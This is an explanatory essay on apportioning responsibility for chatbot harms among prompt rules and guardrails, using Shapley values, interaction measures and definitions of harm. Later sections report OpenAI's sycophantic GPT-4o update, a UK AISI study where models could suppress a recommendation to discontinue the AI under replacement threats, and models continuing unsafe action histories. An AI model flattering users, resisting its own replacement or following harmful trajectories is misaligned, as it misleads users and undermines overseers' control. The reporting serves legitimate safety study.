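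With two agents, A2's Shapley share is the average of two quantities: how much the team would gain from perfecting A2 now, and how much it would gain from perfecting A2 if A1 were already as good as possible. Suppose A2's job is to override A1's mistakes, and each override carries a penalty. If A1 is careless, A2 should override often. But that habit would be wasteful with a perfect A1, so learning to work well with the real A1 can increase the second quantity. In a simulation of this kind, researchers varied how accurately A2 had estimated A1's carelessness, and A2's Shapley share wasn't lowest when the estimate was correct.

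They also prove that no method can satisfy this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition. A method that divides all the blame and keeps the other two conditions will therefore sometimes give an agent more blame when it behaves better. That may be tolerable in a report on a past failure, but such a method would be a bad way to penalise agents that can learn from the penalties.

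Blaming each agent for what it could have improved alone has the same flaws as leave-one-out. In a second simulation, four agents all chose the wrong action, and the team needed at least m of them to choose the right one. When m was 1, the agents' individual blame added up to more than the team's total loss. When m was 2, no agent got any blame, since none could have fixed the problem alone. The Shapley shares added up to the team's total loss in every version.

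Investigators often don't know exactly how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that using a best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame. They suggest giving each agent the smallest share consistent with the evidence, which protects the innocent but leaves part of the loss unassigned.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that using the Shapley value can put the blame on whoever contributes most to a task. In the shop's case, D has the largest share partly because it is so useful for the assistant to give exact figures. This is a good reason not to treat causal shares as a measure of fault. The Court of Appeal avoided the problem by deciding fault separately.

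### Shares in a recorded failure

Engineers use programs called model checkers to search a system's possible behaviour for a way to reach a bad state. If the search succeeds, the program returns the sequence of states that leads there. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices* (2024), Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues use the Shapley value to show which of those states an engineer should look at.

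Their example is a railway with three switches. The first sends the train to either the second or the third, and each of those can send it to its destination or onto an unfinished line. The train goes through the first and second switches and crashes. The second switch alone could have prevented the crash. The first could have sent the train to the third, but that would have helped only if the third had then sent it to its destination. If we assume the worst about the third switch, preventing the crash takes either the second switch or the first and third together. The second switch therefore gets a share of 2/3, and the others get 1/6 each. These shares match those for D, T and W because the single incident has the same structure.

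If we assume the third switch would have worked, the first and second get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. This optimistic version is easy to compute even for large systems, because every state that could have prevented the failure on its own gets an equal share. The pessimistic version is computationally hard, though a program that estimates the shares by random sampling can handle models with thousands of states.

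Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply a similar idea to road accidents. For each moment before a crash, they imagine that some of the vehicles take the safest available action while the others do what they really did, and that afterwards everybody drives as safely as possible. They then use the Shapley value to divide responsibility among the vehicles. They used the method on three cases from the US road safety agency, recreated in a driving simulator. Because the method assumes the safest possible driving after each moment, it gives very little weight to a mistake that good driving could still have corrected.

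### What counts as one rule

A Shapley share depends on how the investigator divides the system into rules. Suppose a harm needs both W and D, so each has a share of 1/2. If someone had instead written W as two lines, "don't mention hazards" and "don't mention protective equipment", and the harm needed both of them as well as D, each of the three lines would get 1/3. W's total share would rise from 1/2 to 2/3, although the assistant would behave as before.

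Duplicating W has the opposite effect. If either copy is enough to remove the warnings, D's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and each copy gets 1/6. For the shop's full table, a second copy of W changes the shares as follows:

| | T | W (all copies) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| W appears once | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| W appears twice | 5.5 | 7 | 17.5 |

A team could look less responsible by including its rule twice. The Shapley value still does better here than leave-one-out, which would give each copy 0.

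Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning. If two of a model's inputs are always identical, every input's share depends on whether the investigator counts those two as one. One might be a protected characteristic, such as race, and the other a perfect stand-in for it. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could then report different results.

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, solves this by putting players into groups. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group come one after another. If the two lines that make up W form a group, the possible orders are:

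- first line, second line, D
- second line, first line, D
- D, first line, second line
- D, second line, first line

D completes the harmful combination in two of the four orders, so it gets 1/2 again, and the two lines get 1/4 each. In the full table with W duplicated, grouping the copies gives them 5 each and restores T's share to 5 and D's to 15.

The investigator still has to choose the groups, and that choice can also change the shares. If, in the single incident, the shop grouped T and W because the marketing department wrote both, D's share would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Grouping lines that express a single instruction is easy to defend, but grouping by department makes sense only if the aim is to divide a bill between departments. Auditors should choose the groups before they see the harm rates.

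### Choosing the comparisons

Shapley shares divide up the difference between the harm with every rule in force and the harm at the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the shares a great deal. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline that sets every input to 0. A man's gender gets a share of 0 if the model codes men as 0 and −10 if it codes men as 1, although the model makes the same prediction either way.

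The shop would face this choice if its managers insisted on keeping D. The baseline would then have D in force and a harm rate of 4, leaving the other 26 to be divided between T and W. T's share would be the average of 6 and 12, which is 9, and W's would be the average of 14 and 20, which is 17. Both are much higher than before, and D no longer gets a share. Both calculations are correct, but the first divides up all 30 harmful conversations and the second only the 26 above the new baseline. Auditors should state which baseline they used and ideally give both sets of shares.

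Some of the comparisons may involve configurations that nobody would deploy. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Changing one input alone produces a combination absent from the model's training data, so the output may mean little. They also cite work showing that someone can exploit this by building a model that discriminates in real cases but gives fair outputs on the artificial ones that a common Shapley method uses.

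This is less of a problem for prompts, because an auditor can run the assistant under each configuration. But some prompts stop making sense when lines are missing. If one line sets a refund limit and another says "ignore this limit for trade customers", the second is meaningless alone. Using the previous version of each rule as the baseline often helps. The investigator could also use the asymmetric Shapley value, which averages only over orders they consider sensible, such as those where the limit comes before its exception. Kumar and colleagues warn that the results then depend on what the investigator already believes about the system.

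Pre-emption is also a problem for the Shapley value. In the refund case, the quick rule and the backup rule each get 1/2 if the shares are calculated from final outcomes alone. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that the backup rule never fired, the quick rule gets the whole share. That is the right answer, but it comes from the test of actual causation rather than from the Shapley value.

A rule can also get a share of 0 even though deleting it would cause harm. Suppose one rule tells the assistant to round doses up and another tells it to round them down. Either alone leads to 10 harmful conversations per 1,000, but when both are in force the assistant ignores them and there are no harmful conversations. Each rule adds 10 if it comes first and removes 10 if it comes second, so both shares are 0, yet deleting either rule would lead to 10 harmful conversations per 1,000. *The Inadequacy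 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that similar results can occur when Shapley values are used to explain a model's predictions. A relevant feature can get a share of 0 while an irrelevant one gets more.

Even when every share is positive, the shares don't show what a repair would achieve. W's share is 10, but deleting W from the current prompt would prevent 20 harmful conversations. Kumar and colleagues explain that a Shapley share averages many effects, and the effect of any specific change is only one of them. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood the results of a popular Shapley tool but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. An audit report that includes Shapley shares should therefore put the leave-one-out effects next to them.

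### Estimating shares when there are many rules

An exact calculation needs the harm rate for all 2ⁿ configurations of n rules. With 20 rules, there are 1,048,576 configurations, and testing each in 1,000 conversations would take over a billion conversations. Chen and colleagues note that computing Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so a fast exact method for every case is very unlikely to exist.

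The simplest approximation is to sample orders at random. For each order, the auditor adds the rules one at a time and records the change in harm from each, then averages each rule's changes across the orders. With 20 rules, each order passes through 19 configurations between the two that all orders share, which are no rules and all 20. Two hundred orders therefore need at most (200 × 19) + 2 = 3,802 configurations, or under 0.4% of the full number. The averages are unbiased estimates, and they add up to the total harm because the changes in every order do.

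Estimates from a sample of orders have random error, which is largest for rules whose effect depends heavily on the order. D's effect in the shop's table ranges from 4 to 28. If the shop estimated D's share of 15 from 100 random orders, the estimate would typically be off by about 1. Halving that error would take four times as many orders.

All of this assumes that a configuration has one definite harm rate, but a language model's replies can vary from run to run. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which Shapley conditions still hold when replies vary.

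The shares may not add up to the measured total, as the efficiency property requires, if the auditor runs the model again each time a configuration comes up. In the exact calculation, each intermediate harm rate appears once as the result of adding a rule and once as the starting point for adding the next, so the two cancel out. With separate runs, the two figures may differ, and the difference stays in the sum.

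Saving the result for each configuration and reusing it restores efficiency, so the shares add up exactly to the total. It also reduces the number of evaluations for ten rules from 10,240 to 1,024. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing one answer can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging several runs of each configuration reduces the noise, but the shares still may not add up exactly if the auditor collects new runs for every comparison.

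They also tested a shortcut that considers only combinations of neighbouring parts of the prompt and leaves everything outside a small window in place. It needs far fewer runs when there are many parts, but it violates efficiency and symmetry, even if the model always gives the same answer. Two rules with the same effect could get different shares because of their positions in the prompt.

According to Naudot and colleagues, the ordinary Shapley calculation still satisfies symmetry and the null player condition when answers vary. These guarantees apply only if the measured results show two rules having identical effects or a rule having no effect. With random answers, a rule that does nothing will almost always seem to have some effect. An auditor can estimate the size of this error by adding a harmless line to the prompt, such as a sentence about the shop's opening hours, and treating it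 as an extra rule. Its share should be close to 0. If it is 4, the shop shouldn't rely much on T's share of 5.

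## Measuring the interaction itself

A set of shares can hide the most important finding, that a combination of rules did the harm. Suppose another shop has the same three rules, but they don't interact. T always adds 5 harmful conversations per 1,000, W adds 10 and D adds 15, whichever other rules are in force. This shop's Shapley values are 5, 10 and 15, the same as the garden shop's. Yet deleting D would leave this shop with 15 harmful conversations per 1,000 and the garden shop with only 2. To tell the two shops apart, we have to measure the effects of combinations before splitting them among the rules.

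### Dividends

The usual measure is the dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote about it in 1963. The dividend of a set of rules is the part of the harm that belongs to the whole set acting together and to none of its smaller subsets. To calculate it, we take the harm rate with only those rules in force and subtract the dividend of every smaller set inside it:

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(R), summed over every smaller set R inside S.

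| Set of rules | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0 | 0 |
| W | 2 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| T, W | 2 − 0 − 2 | 0 |
| T, D | 10 − 0 − 4 | 6 |
| W, D | 18 − 2 − 4 | 12 |
| T, W, D | 30 − (0 + 2 + 4 + 0 + 6 + 12) | 6 |

The dividends add up to 30. Single rules account for 6 of the harmful conversations and combinations for the other 24. In the other shop, single rules account for all 30.

With each rule set to 1 or 0 as before, the garden shop's whole table fits in one line:

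harm = 2W + 4D + 6TD + 12WD + 6TWD.

This makes it easy to predict the result of a repair. Deleting T removes the two terms that contain T, which prevents 6 + 6 = 12 harmful conversations. Deleting both T and W removes everything except 4D and prevents 26. The separate effects of deleting T and W add up to 32, not 26, because each includes the last term.

*Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (Molina, Tejada and Weiss, 2020) uses dividends to divide the credit for sales among advertising channels. The paper's formula for the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its set.

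| Dividend | T's part | W's part | D's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: 2 | | 2 | |
| D: 4 | | | 4 |
| T, D: 6 | 3 | | 3 |
| W, D: 12 | | 6 | 6 |
| T, W, D: 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Dividends can be negative. In the earlier example of two rules that round doses up and down, each rule has a dividend of 10 and the pair has a dividend of −20. Each rule's Shapley value is 10 − 20/2 = 0, but the dividends show that each rule is dangerous alone and that the two cancel out. Duplicated rules also have a negative joint dividend, as do filters that block the same messages.

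Cancellation can happen inside a single dividend too. The garden shop's figure of 6 for all three rules is 12 − 6. The 12 comes from the customers whose injuries required all three rules, and the −6 comes from those whose injuries required D with either T or W. For each customer in the second group, T and D are enough to cause the injury, and so are W and D, so each pair gets a dividend of 1. With all three rules in force, the two pair dividends would count one injury twice, so the three-rule dividend has to subtract 1.

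With 12 customers of that kind instead of 6, the three-rule dividend would have been 0, even though 12 other people would have escaped injury if any one of the rules had been missing. A dividend of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a combination is harmless. This can't happen in Molina and colleagues' basic model, because they credit each sale to exactly one set of channels, the ones where the customer saw the advertisement. The shop's alternative list of customers works the same way, and its dividends are the numbers of customers on the list.

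### Interactions between pairs

Ten rules have 1,023 dividends, which is too many to read, so auditors will often look at pairs. The interaction between two rules is the amount by which one changes the effect of the other:

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither).

The remaining rules stay fixed throughout. *Faith-Shap* (2022), a paper on measuring interactions in machine learning, calls this quantity a discrete derivative. It equals the pair's dividend when all the remaining rules are off, but can be quite different when they are on.

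| Pair | Interaction with the third rule off | Interaction with the third rule on | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, W | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| T, D | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| W, D | 12 | 18 | 15 |

The last column is the pairwise Shapley interaction index. When there are more than three rules, it is a weighted average over every set of other rules. The index is useful for ranking pairs, and here it correctly ranks the pair of missing warnings and exact figures first. But it doesn't divide the harm into shares. The three figures add up to 27, although combinations account for only 24 harmful conversations, because each pair's index includes half of the three-rule dividend.

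The measured interaction between T and W depends on which other rules are in force. Their dividend is 0, because a joking reply without warnings does no extra harm if it contains no figure. In the live prompt, where D is in force, their interaction is 6. An auditor investigating a deployed prompt should therefore start with all the rules in force and remove them one and two at a time. For ten rules, this takes 56 configurations: the full prompt, ten with one rule missing and 45 with two missing.

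Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring a single effect because an interaction combines at least four harm rates, each with random error. If the shop had tested each configuration on a new random sample of 1,000 conversations, the three-rule dividend would typically be off by about 8, more than the dividend itself. Replaying the same 1,000 conversations under every configuration, as the shop did, roughly halves that error.

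### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to a combination of changes.

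OpenAI usually tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated that model. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have played a part in "tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

The suspected mechanism involves reinforcement learning, in which a company scores a model's answers and trains it to produce more like the ones that score well. The score combines several reward signals. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but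 had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The warning signs before the launch were weak. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

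OpenAI's account describes the decisions in detail but gives almost no measurements. It doesn't include rates of sycophancy before and after the update, or results for a model with one of the changes left out. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence can't establish an interaction. Each change had looked good individually, but that is weak evidence because the tests weren't measuring sycophancy. Each change might have made the model slightly more sycophantic, and nobody noticed until the small increases added up. If so, every combination of changes would have a dividend of 0.

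To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with some of the changes and not others. The three changes it named give eight possible versions, each needing its own training run. That is far more expensive than deleting a line from a prompt, as Anthropic did when it investigated the length limit in Claude Code. The quick repair doesn't settle the question either, because editing the system prompt helped even though OpenAI thought the problem came from training.

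### Good rules that work badly together

Researchers studied a similar problem in the 1980s in expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying many rules. Wilkins and Ma (1989), in *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases*, called a set of rules sociopathic if every rule is good individually but a subset of them performs better than the whole set, regardless of how much computing power is available. They argued that almost all sets of probabilistic rules are sociopathic.

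Probabilistic rules are expected to be wrong sometimes. In one of Wilkins and Ma's examples, a medical rule treats surgery and a certain type of infection as evidence for the bacterium *Klebsiella*. Among 104 past cases, the rule applied to 10 of the 23 patients who had *Klebsiella* and to 8 of the 81 who didn't. Its strength was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1. An engineer could narrow "surgery" to "neurosurgery", which would reduce the 8 mistakes to 2. But the narrower rule has a strength of 0.92, so it is harder for other rules to outweigh the remaining mistakes.

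Fixing one case at a time can also lead to a dead end. In another example, six rules diagnose ten cases and get two wrong. An engineer who starts with the first wrong case finds that rules 4 and 5 both contributed to the error. Deleting rule 4 would spoil a different case, so the engineer deletes rule 5. One case is still wrong, and no further deletion can get all ten right. But deleting rules 1 and 4 from the original set would have got all ten right, so whether to delete rule 4 depends on whether rule 1 is still there.

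Wilkins and Ma proved that finding the best selection of rules is NP-hard, as is computing Shapley values. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a set of rules and cases. Each true-or-false variable becomes a rule that the engineer can keep or delete, and each condition becomes a case to diagnose. A selection that gets every case right would solve the puzzle. The proof relies on a specially chosen way of combining evidence, so the problem might still be easier for a particular system.

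Their practical remedy considers all the misdiagnosed cases together and ranks the rules that contributed to the errors, using penalties that also reflect each rule's effect on correct diagnoses. It deletes the worst few rules, reruns every case and repeats while the number of errors keeps falling. If errors increase, it restores the last rules deleted and tries deleting fewer.

In a test on 112 hospital cases, this procedure deleted 21 of about 370 rules and raised the number of correct diagnoses from 73 to 80. Correct diagnoses of primary brain tumours rose from 3 to 10 out of 16, but those of bacterial meningitis fell from 14 to 12 out of 16. Wilkins and Ma chose the deletions using the same 112 cases, so the result may overstate how well the smaller rule set would do on new patients. They planned to repeat the test with separate cases.

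A company that approves prompt lines one at a time could easily end up with a sociopathic prompt. But the remedy needs a performance measure that includes usefulness. If the garden shop counted only injuries, dropping all three of its rules would score best.

### Testing many factors at once

The shop's table of eight configurations is a small factorial experiment, which is an experiment that varies several factors together. Every configuration provides information about every rule. For example, the average harm rate is 10.5 in the four configurations with T and 6 in the four without it, so T's average effect is 4.5, which is its Banzhaf index from the previous section. The same eight results also give the effects of W and D and all the interactions.

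Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a much larger factorial experiment on a much simpler task. They asked two small language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, to complete "3+2=". Each prompt could include one of seven instructions or none, and any selection from ten worked examples, five of which were wrong, before the question. They tested all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. They scored each prompt by dividing the probability the model gave to the answer "5" by the probability it gave to "5" when the prompt contained only the question.

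They then used regression, which looks for the formula that best predicts the score. The simplest version has one number for each component:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error,

where each x is 1 if that component is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. This additive formula explained 72% of the variation in Mistral's scores and 76% in GPT-OSS's. The numbers it assigned to the components were also very close to their Shapley values, with correlations of 0.969 and 0.997. Some effects were odd. "Pretend you're a math expert" made GPT-OSS much worse.

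Interactions can be important despite these percentages, as the garden shop shows. An additive formula fitted to its eight harm rates explains 80% of the variation, although combinations account for 24 of the 30 harmful conversations. The formula fits badly at the configuration the shop actually uses, with all three rules in force, where it predicts 22.5 harmful conversations per 1,000 and the true figure is 30. With no rules in force, it predicts −6 when the true figure is 0.

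Regression can include interactions through terms such as b₁₂x₁x₂, which matters only when both components are present. If every possible term is included, the coefficients are the dividends. Lauziere and colleagues added terms for sets of up to four worked examples. The share of variation explained rose to about 85% for Mistral, but to at most about 80% for GPT-OSS. Most of the terms they found for pairs of wrong examples were positive, so two wrong examples together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. One wrong example may already do much of the damage that a second would do.

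### The UK study of unsanctioned behaviour

With more factors, nobody can test every combination. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, varied 12 factors that might lead AI models to act against what people want. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the AI or a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals. The other six included instructions to act independently, the date and the amount of irrelevant material. Some factors had up to eight possible values, so one scenario could have more than seven million combinations.

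The researchers chose each factor's value at random, independently of the others. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated environments, most of them office tasks. In one, the model sorted messages for a chief executive and could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the AI. Such behaviour was rare at first, so the researchers adjusted the environments until it appeared and chose some values more often than others, such as goal conflict, which was present in 75% of samples. The results are therefore better evidence about what changes the behaviour than about how often it happens in ordinary use.

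UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that four factors had the largest effects on the rate of unsanctioned behaviour: giving the AI a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. The first two each changed the rate by a factor of roughly 1.5.

These estimates come from an additive logistic model, which predicts odds instead of rates. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The formula is

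odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

with one c for each factor. Each factor therefore multiplies the odds by a certain amount, whatever the others are doing. If goal instructions and goal conflict each multiply the odds by 1.5, the formula automatically predicts that both together multiply them by 2.25. That figure is an assumption of the model, and someone would have to compare it with the results for the two together to find out whether it is right.

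Järviniemi and colleagues did little of this checking. They tested whether the prospect of the AI's action succeeding mattered more when the AI had a goal, had no oversight or had certain instructions about reasoning. They found no significant interactions and didn't look further, because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects, harder to estimate and likely to average out across models and environments. These are sensible reasons for not looking further in pooled data, but a particular model could still have interactions in a particular situation.

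The study found that some effects depended heavily on the environment or the model. In one environment, a user asked the AI to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counted as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict, but often failed to when there was one, frequently because they asked the user for clarification first. When the researchers left out this environment and three others where the behaviour was ambiguous, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable models. An average over all the models would also hide the differing effects of irrelevant material, which increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference to Google's.

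The researchers also checked how much of the predictable variation their formula captured in a few selected cases. A version with extra factors specific to each environment captured about half of it on average. Interactions may account for some of the rest, as may other things, such as a random choice of which documents the model saw.

### Rates and odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale we use. Suppose unsanctioned behaviour happens 1% of the time, and each of two factors doubles the odds. Either factor alone raises the rate to just under 2%. Both together multiply the odds by four, which gives a rate of 3.9%. Adding the two separate increases to the original 1% would predict about 3%. The factors therefore interact on the scale of rates but not on the scale of odds.

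If the starting rate is 50%, each of the same two factors alone raises it to 67%, and both together raise it to 80%. Adding the two separate increases would predict 83%, so the interaction in rates is negative.

In the garden shop's figures, the direction of the interaction between T and W also depends on how the expected harm rate is calculated. With D always in force, the harm rate is 4 without T and W, 10 with T alone, 18 with W alone and 30 with both. The rate with both is higher than the 24 expected from adding the increases, but lower than the 44 expected from multiplying the odds.

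Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. Odds make sense for comparing models with very different starting rates, but rates are better for counting injuries, because four extra injuries per 1,000 conversations are equally bad whatever the starting rate. Auditors who report an interaction should say which scale they used and give the four rates they calculated it from.

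Rates near 0% or 100% need particular care. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models a record of three harmful steps and asked them to choose the next action. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. With one sentence added to the system prompt asking for consistency with the earlier steps, they chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already chose unsafe actions 76% of the time without the sentence, so its rate could rise by at most 24 percentage points, and its smaller increase doesn't mean the sentence influenced it less. Proving that the sentence and the harmful record interact would also require results for the same sentence with a harmless record, where it would presumably do little damage.

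### How many rules usually combine

If harmful combinations rarely involve more than two or three rules, auditors can find most of them without testing every combination. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions it took to trigger a failure in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to high and the time to 20 minutes, the failure takes two conditions.

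One study analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. In recalls of medical devices, 109 reports had enough detail to count the conditions that triggered each failure. Testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.

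The US standards agency NIST now calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all combinations of four to six settings when strong assurance is necessary. Testers can do this efficiently with a covering array, a list of tests that includes every combination up to a chosen size. For pairs among ten rules, six configurations are enough. One configuration has no rules in force. Each rule is in force in three of the other five, and no two rules are in force in the same three. The six configurations therefore test every pair with both rules in force, with each rule in force without the other, and with neither in force.

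A covering array is useful for finding failures but not for explaining them. The garden shop could cover every pair with four configurations: no rules, T and W, T and D, and W and D. The harm rates would be 0, 2, 10 and 18, which is enough to show that there is a problem. But the shop wouldn't know how much of the 10 under T and D came from D alone, and it wouldn't have tested all three rules together.

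Applying these numbers to prompts also calls for caution. Kuhn and colleagues studied software whose settings had clear values, and warned that the approach may work less well where failures depend on sequences of events. Software failures that need many unusual conditions are also less likely to occur and be reported. But all the lines in a prompt are normally in force in every conversation, so a harmful combination of eight lines would always be active.

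One quick check is to measure the dividends of single rules and pairs, add them up and compare the total with the full prompt's harm rate. For the garden shop, the total is 24 and the harm rate is 30, so single rules and pairs can't explain all of the harm.

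## Judging guardrails that failed to stop the harm

Unlike the garden shop's three rules, which did harm by being in force, a guardrail contributes to harm by being absent or failing to work, so investigators have to test it differently.

Suppose the shop adds a filter that should block any reply giving a dose without a warning. In the single incident, the filter misses the reply, perhaps because of the joke, and the customer gets hurt. To test whether the filter's failure caused the injury, the investigators have to compare the incident with one in which the filter catches the reply. The customer then comes to no harm, so the failure is a but-for cause. Switching the filter off, as they would any other rule, tests only whether its presence caused the injury, which nobody suspected. The customer still gets hurt, so the filter's leave-one-out effect is correctly 0.

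Too many things pass this test. Another filter might have caught the reply, and so might an employee who read every reply before the customer saw it. The shop had neither, and if either would have worked, its absence is a but-for cause of the injury. So is the absence of any other safeguard that would have worked, including those nobody thought of. Degrees of responsibility don't narrow the list, because every but-for cause has a degree of 1.

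Counting failures doesn't help either. If a harmful reply gets past five filters, the company has five failures on record, and each is a but-for cause of the harm. An auditor who looked only at the logs would favour a company that never installed a filter, because it would have no failures on record.

### What was supposed to happen

People usually limit the list of causes by considering what should have happened. If a neighbour promises to water someone's plants and forgets, most people would say that the neighbour's forgetting killed the plants. Everyone else on the street also failed to water the plants, but nobody had expected them to.

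Halpern formalizes this idea by ranking situations by how normal they are. Under this ranking, the failure of a filter that the shop's safety policy requires would count as a cause, but the absence of a doctor who checks every reply about pool chemicals probably would not.

Whether a guardrail's failure counts as a cause can depend on what "normal" means. Suppose a filter catches only 30% of the replies it should block. If "normal" means frequent, missing a reply is normal for this filter, so its failure is not a cause. The failure does count as a cause if "normal" means what the safety policy requires. The policy seems the better standard for guardrails, because otherwise a company could excuse a filter by showing that it had never worked well.

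Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, apply the norm to the outcome instead. They give each possible outcome a utility, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the person affected. They also choose a default utility, which sets the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the outcome was worse than the default.
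- H2: the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" follows the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, and failing to act can count as an event. *Strict* harm also requires condition H3, that the alternative would not have left the person worse off.

H1 separates harming people from merely failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is not having them, and H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be receiving them, and Batman's decision would have harmed him. Similarly, a customer who doesn't tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

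Another of their examples closely resembles a failed filter. A hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do, but the system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital might reply that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. A company whose filter outperforms human moderators could make the same argument about every harmful reply the filter misses.

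### Who chooses the default

One objection is that the choice of default can decide the verdict, and the definition includes no rule for choosing it. Beckers and colleagues accept that they have no general method, but they regard the flexibility as an advantage. For example, people disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain has harmed the patient, and under the definition this is a disagreement about the default. That is a good reply if the aim is to understand a dispute, but an auditor also has to settle it, and so needs a default that, like a standard of normality, dates from before the incident.

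The default also doesn't shorten the list of missing guardrails. An injured customer is worse off than any sensible default, so H1 holds whichever missing guardrail we consider. H2 can hold for the employee who never read the reply, just as it does for the filter that failed. Any limit on the list has to come from the alternatives that the investigator includes in the model.

A self-driving car example shows how those alternatives can change the verdict. The car detects a stationary vehicle that it is on course to hit within 8 seconds. Its manufacturer assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car doesn't alert the driver, Bob, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. If the car's only options were to hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have avoided both crashes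 if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and the model includes an alert as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead compares what happened with what would have happened under a default action or policy, which the investigator again has to choose. This works better for guardrails that nobody built. If the default is to run every filter an industry standard requires, a company that left one out departed from the default, but a company that ran them all did no harm by not also employing a doctor.

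Beckers and colleagues object that this approach can miss real harm. A doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has harmed the patient, though by accident. But if following the guidelines is the default action, there was no harm by this definition, because the doctor did exactly that. An auditor could use a default outcome to decide whether the customer was harmed, and a default set of guardrails to decide which missing guardrails the company should have had.

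### Two filters with the same blind spots

Once an auditor has chosen which guardrails to examine, they measure how much each one contributes. Suppose a company checks its chatbot's replies with two filters. Filter A catches 90% of harmful replies and filter B catches 80%. How many they catch together depends on whether they miss the same ones.

If the two filters' misses are independent, B catches 80% of the harmful replies that A misses. This adds 8 percentage points, so together they catch 98%. If their misses mostly overlap, B might catch only 20% of the replies that A misses, which adds 2 points for a total of 92%. Four times as many harmful replies then get through, even though each filter catches the same share as before when tested alone.

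| Per 100 harmful replies | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| A alone catches | 90 | 90 |
| B alone catches | 80 | 80 |
| A and B together catch | 98 | 92 |
| B adds to A | 8 | 2 |
| B's Shapley share | (80 + 8)/2 = 44 | (80 + 2)/2 = 41 |

The overlap removes three-quarters of what B adds to A, but B's Shapley share hardly changes, because the share is the average of B's benefit with A running and its benefit without A. Even if B caught nothing that A missed, and so added nothing to A, its share would still be 40.

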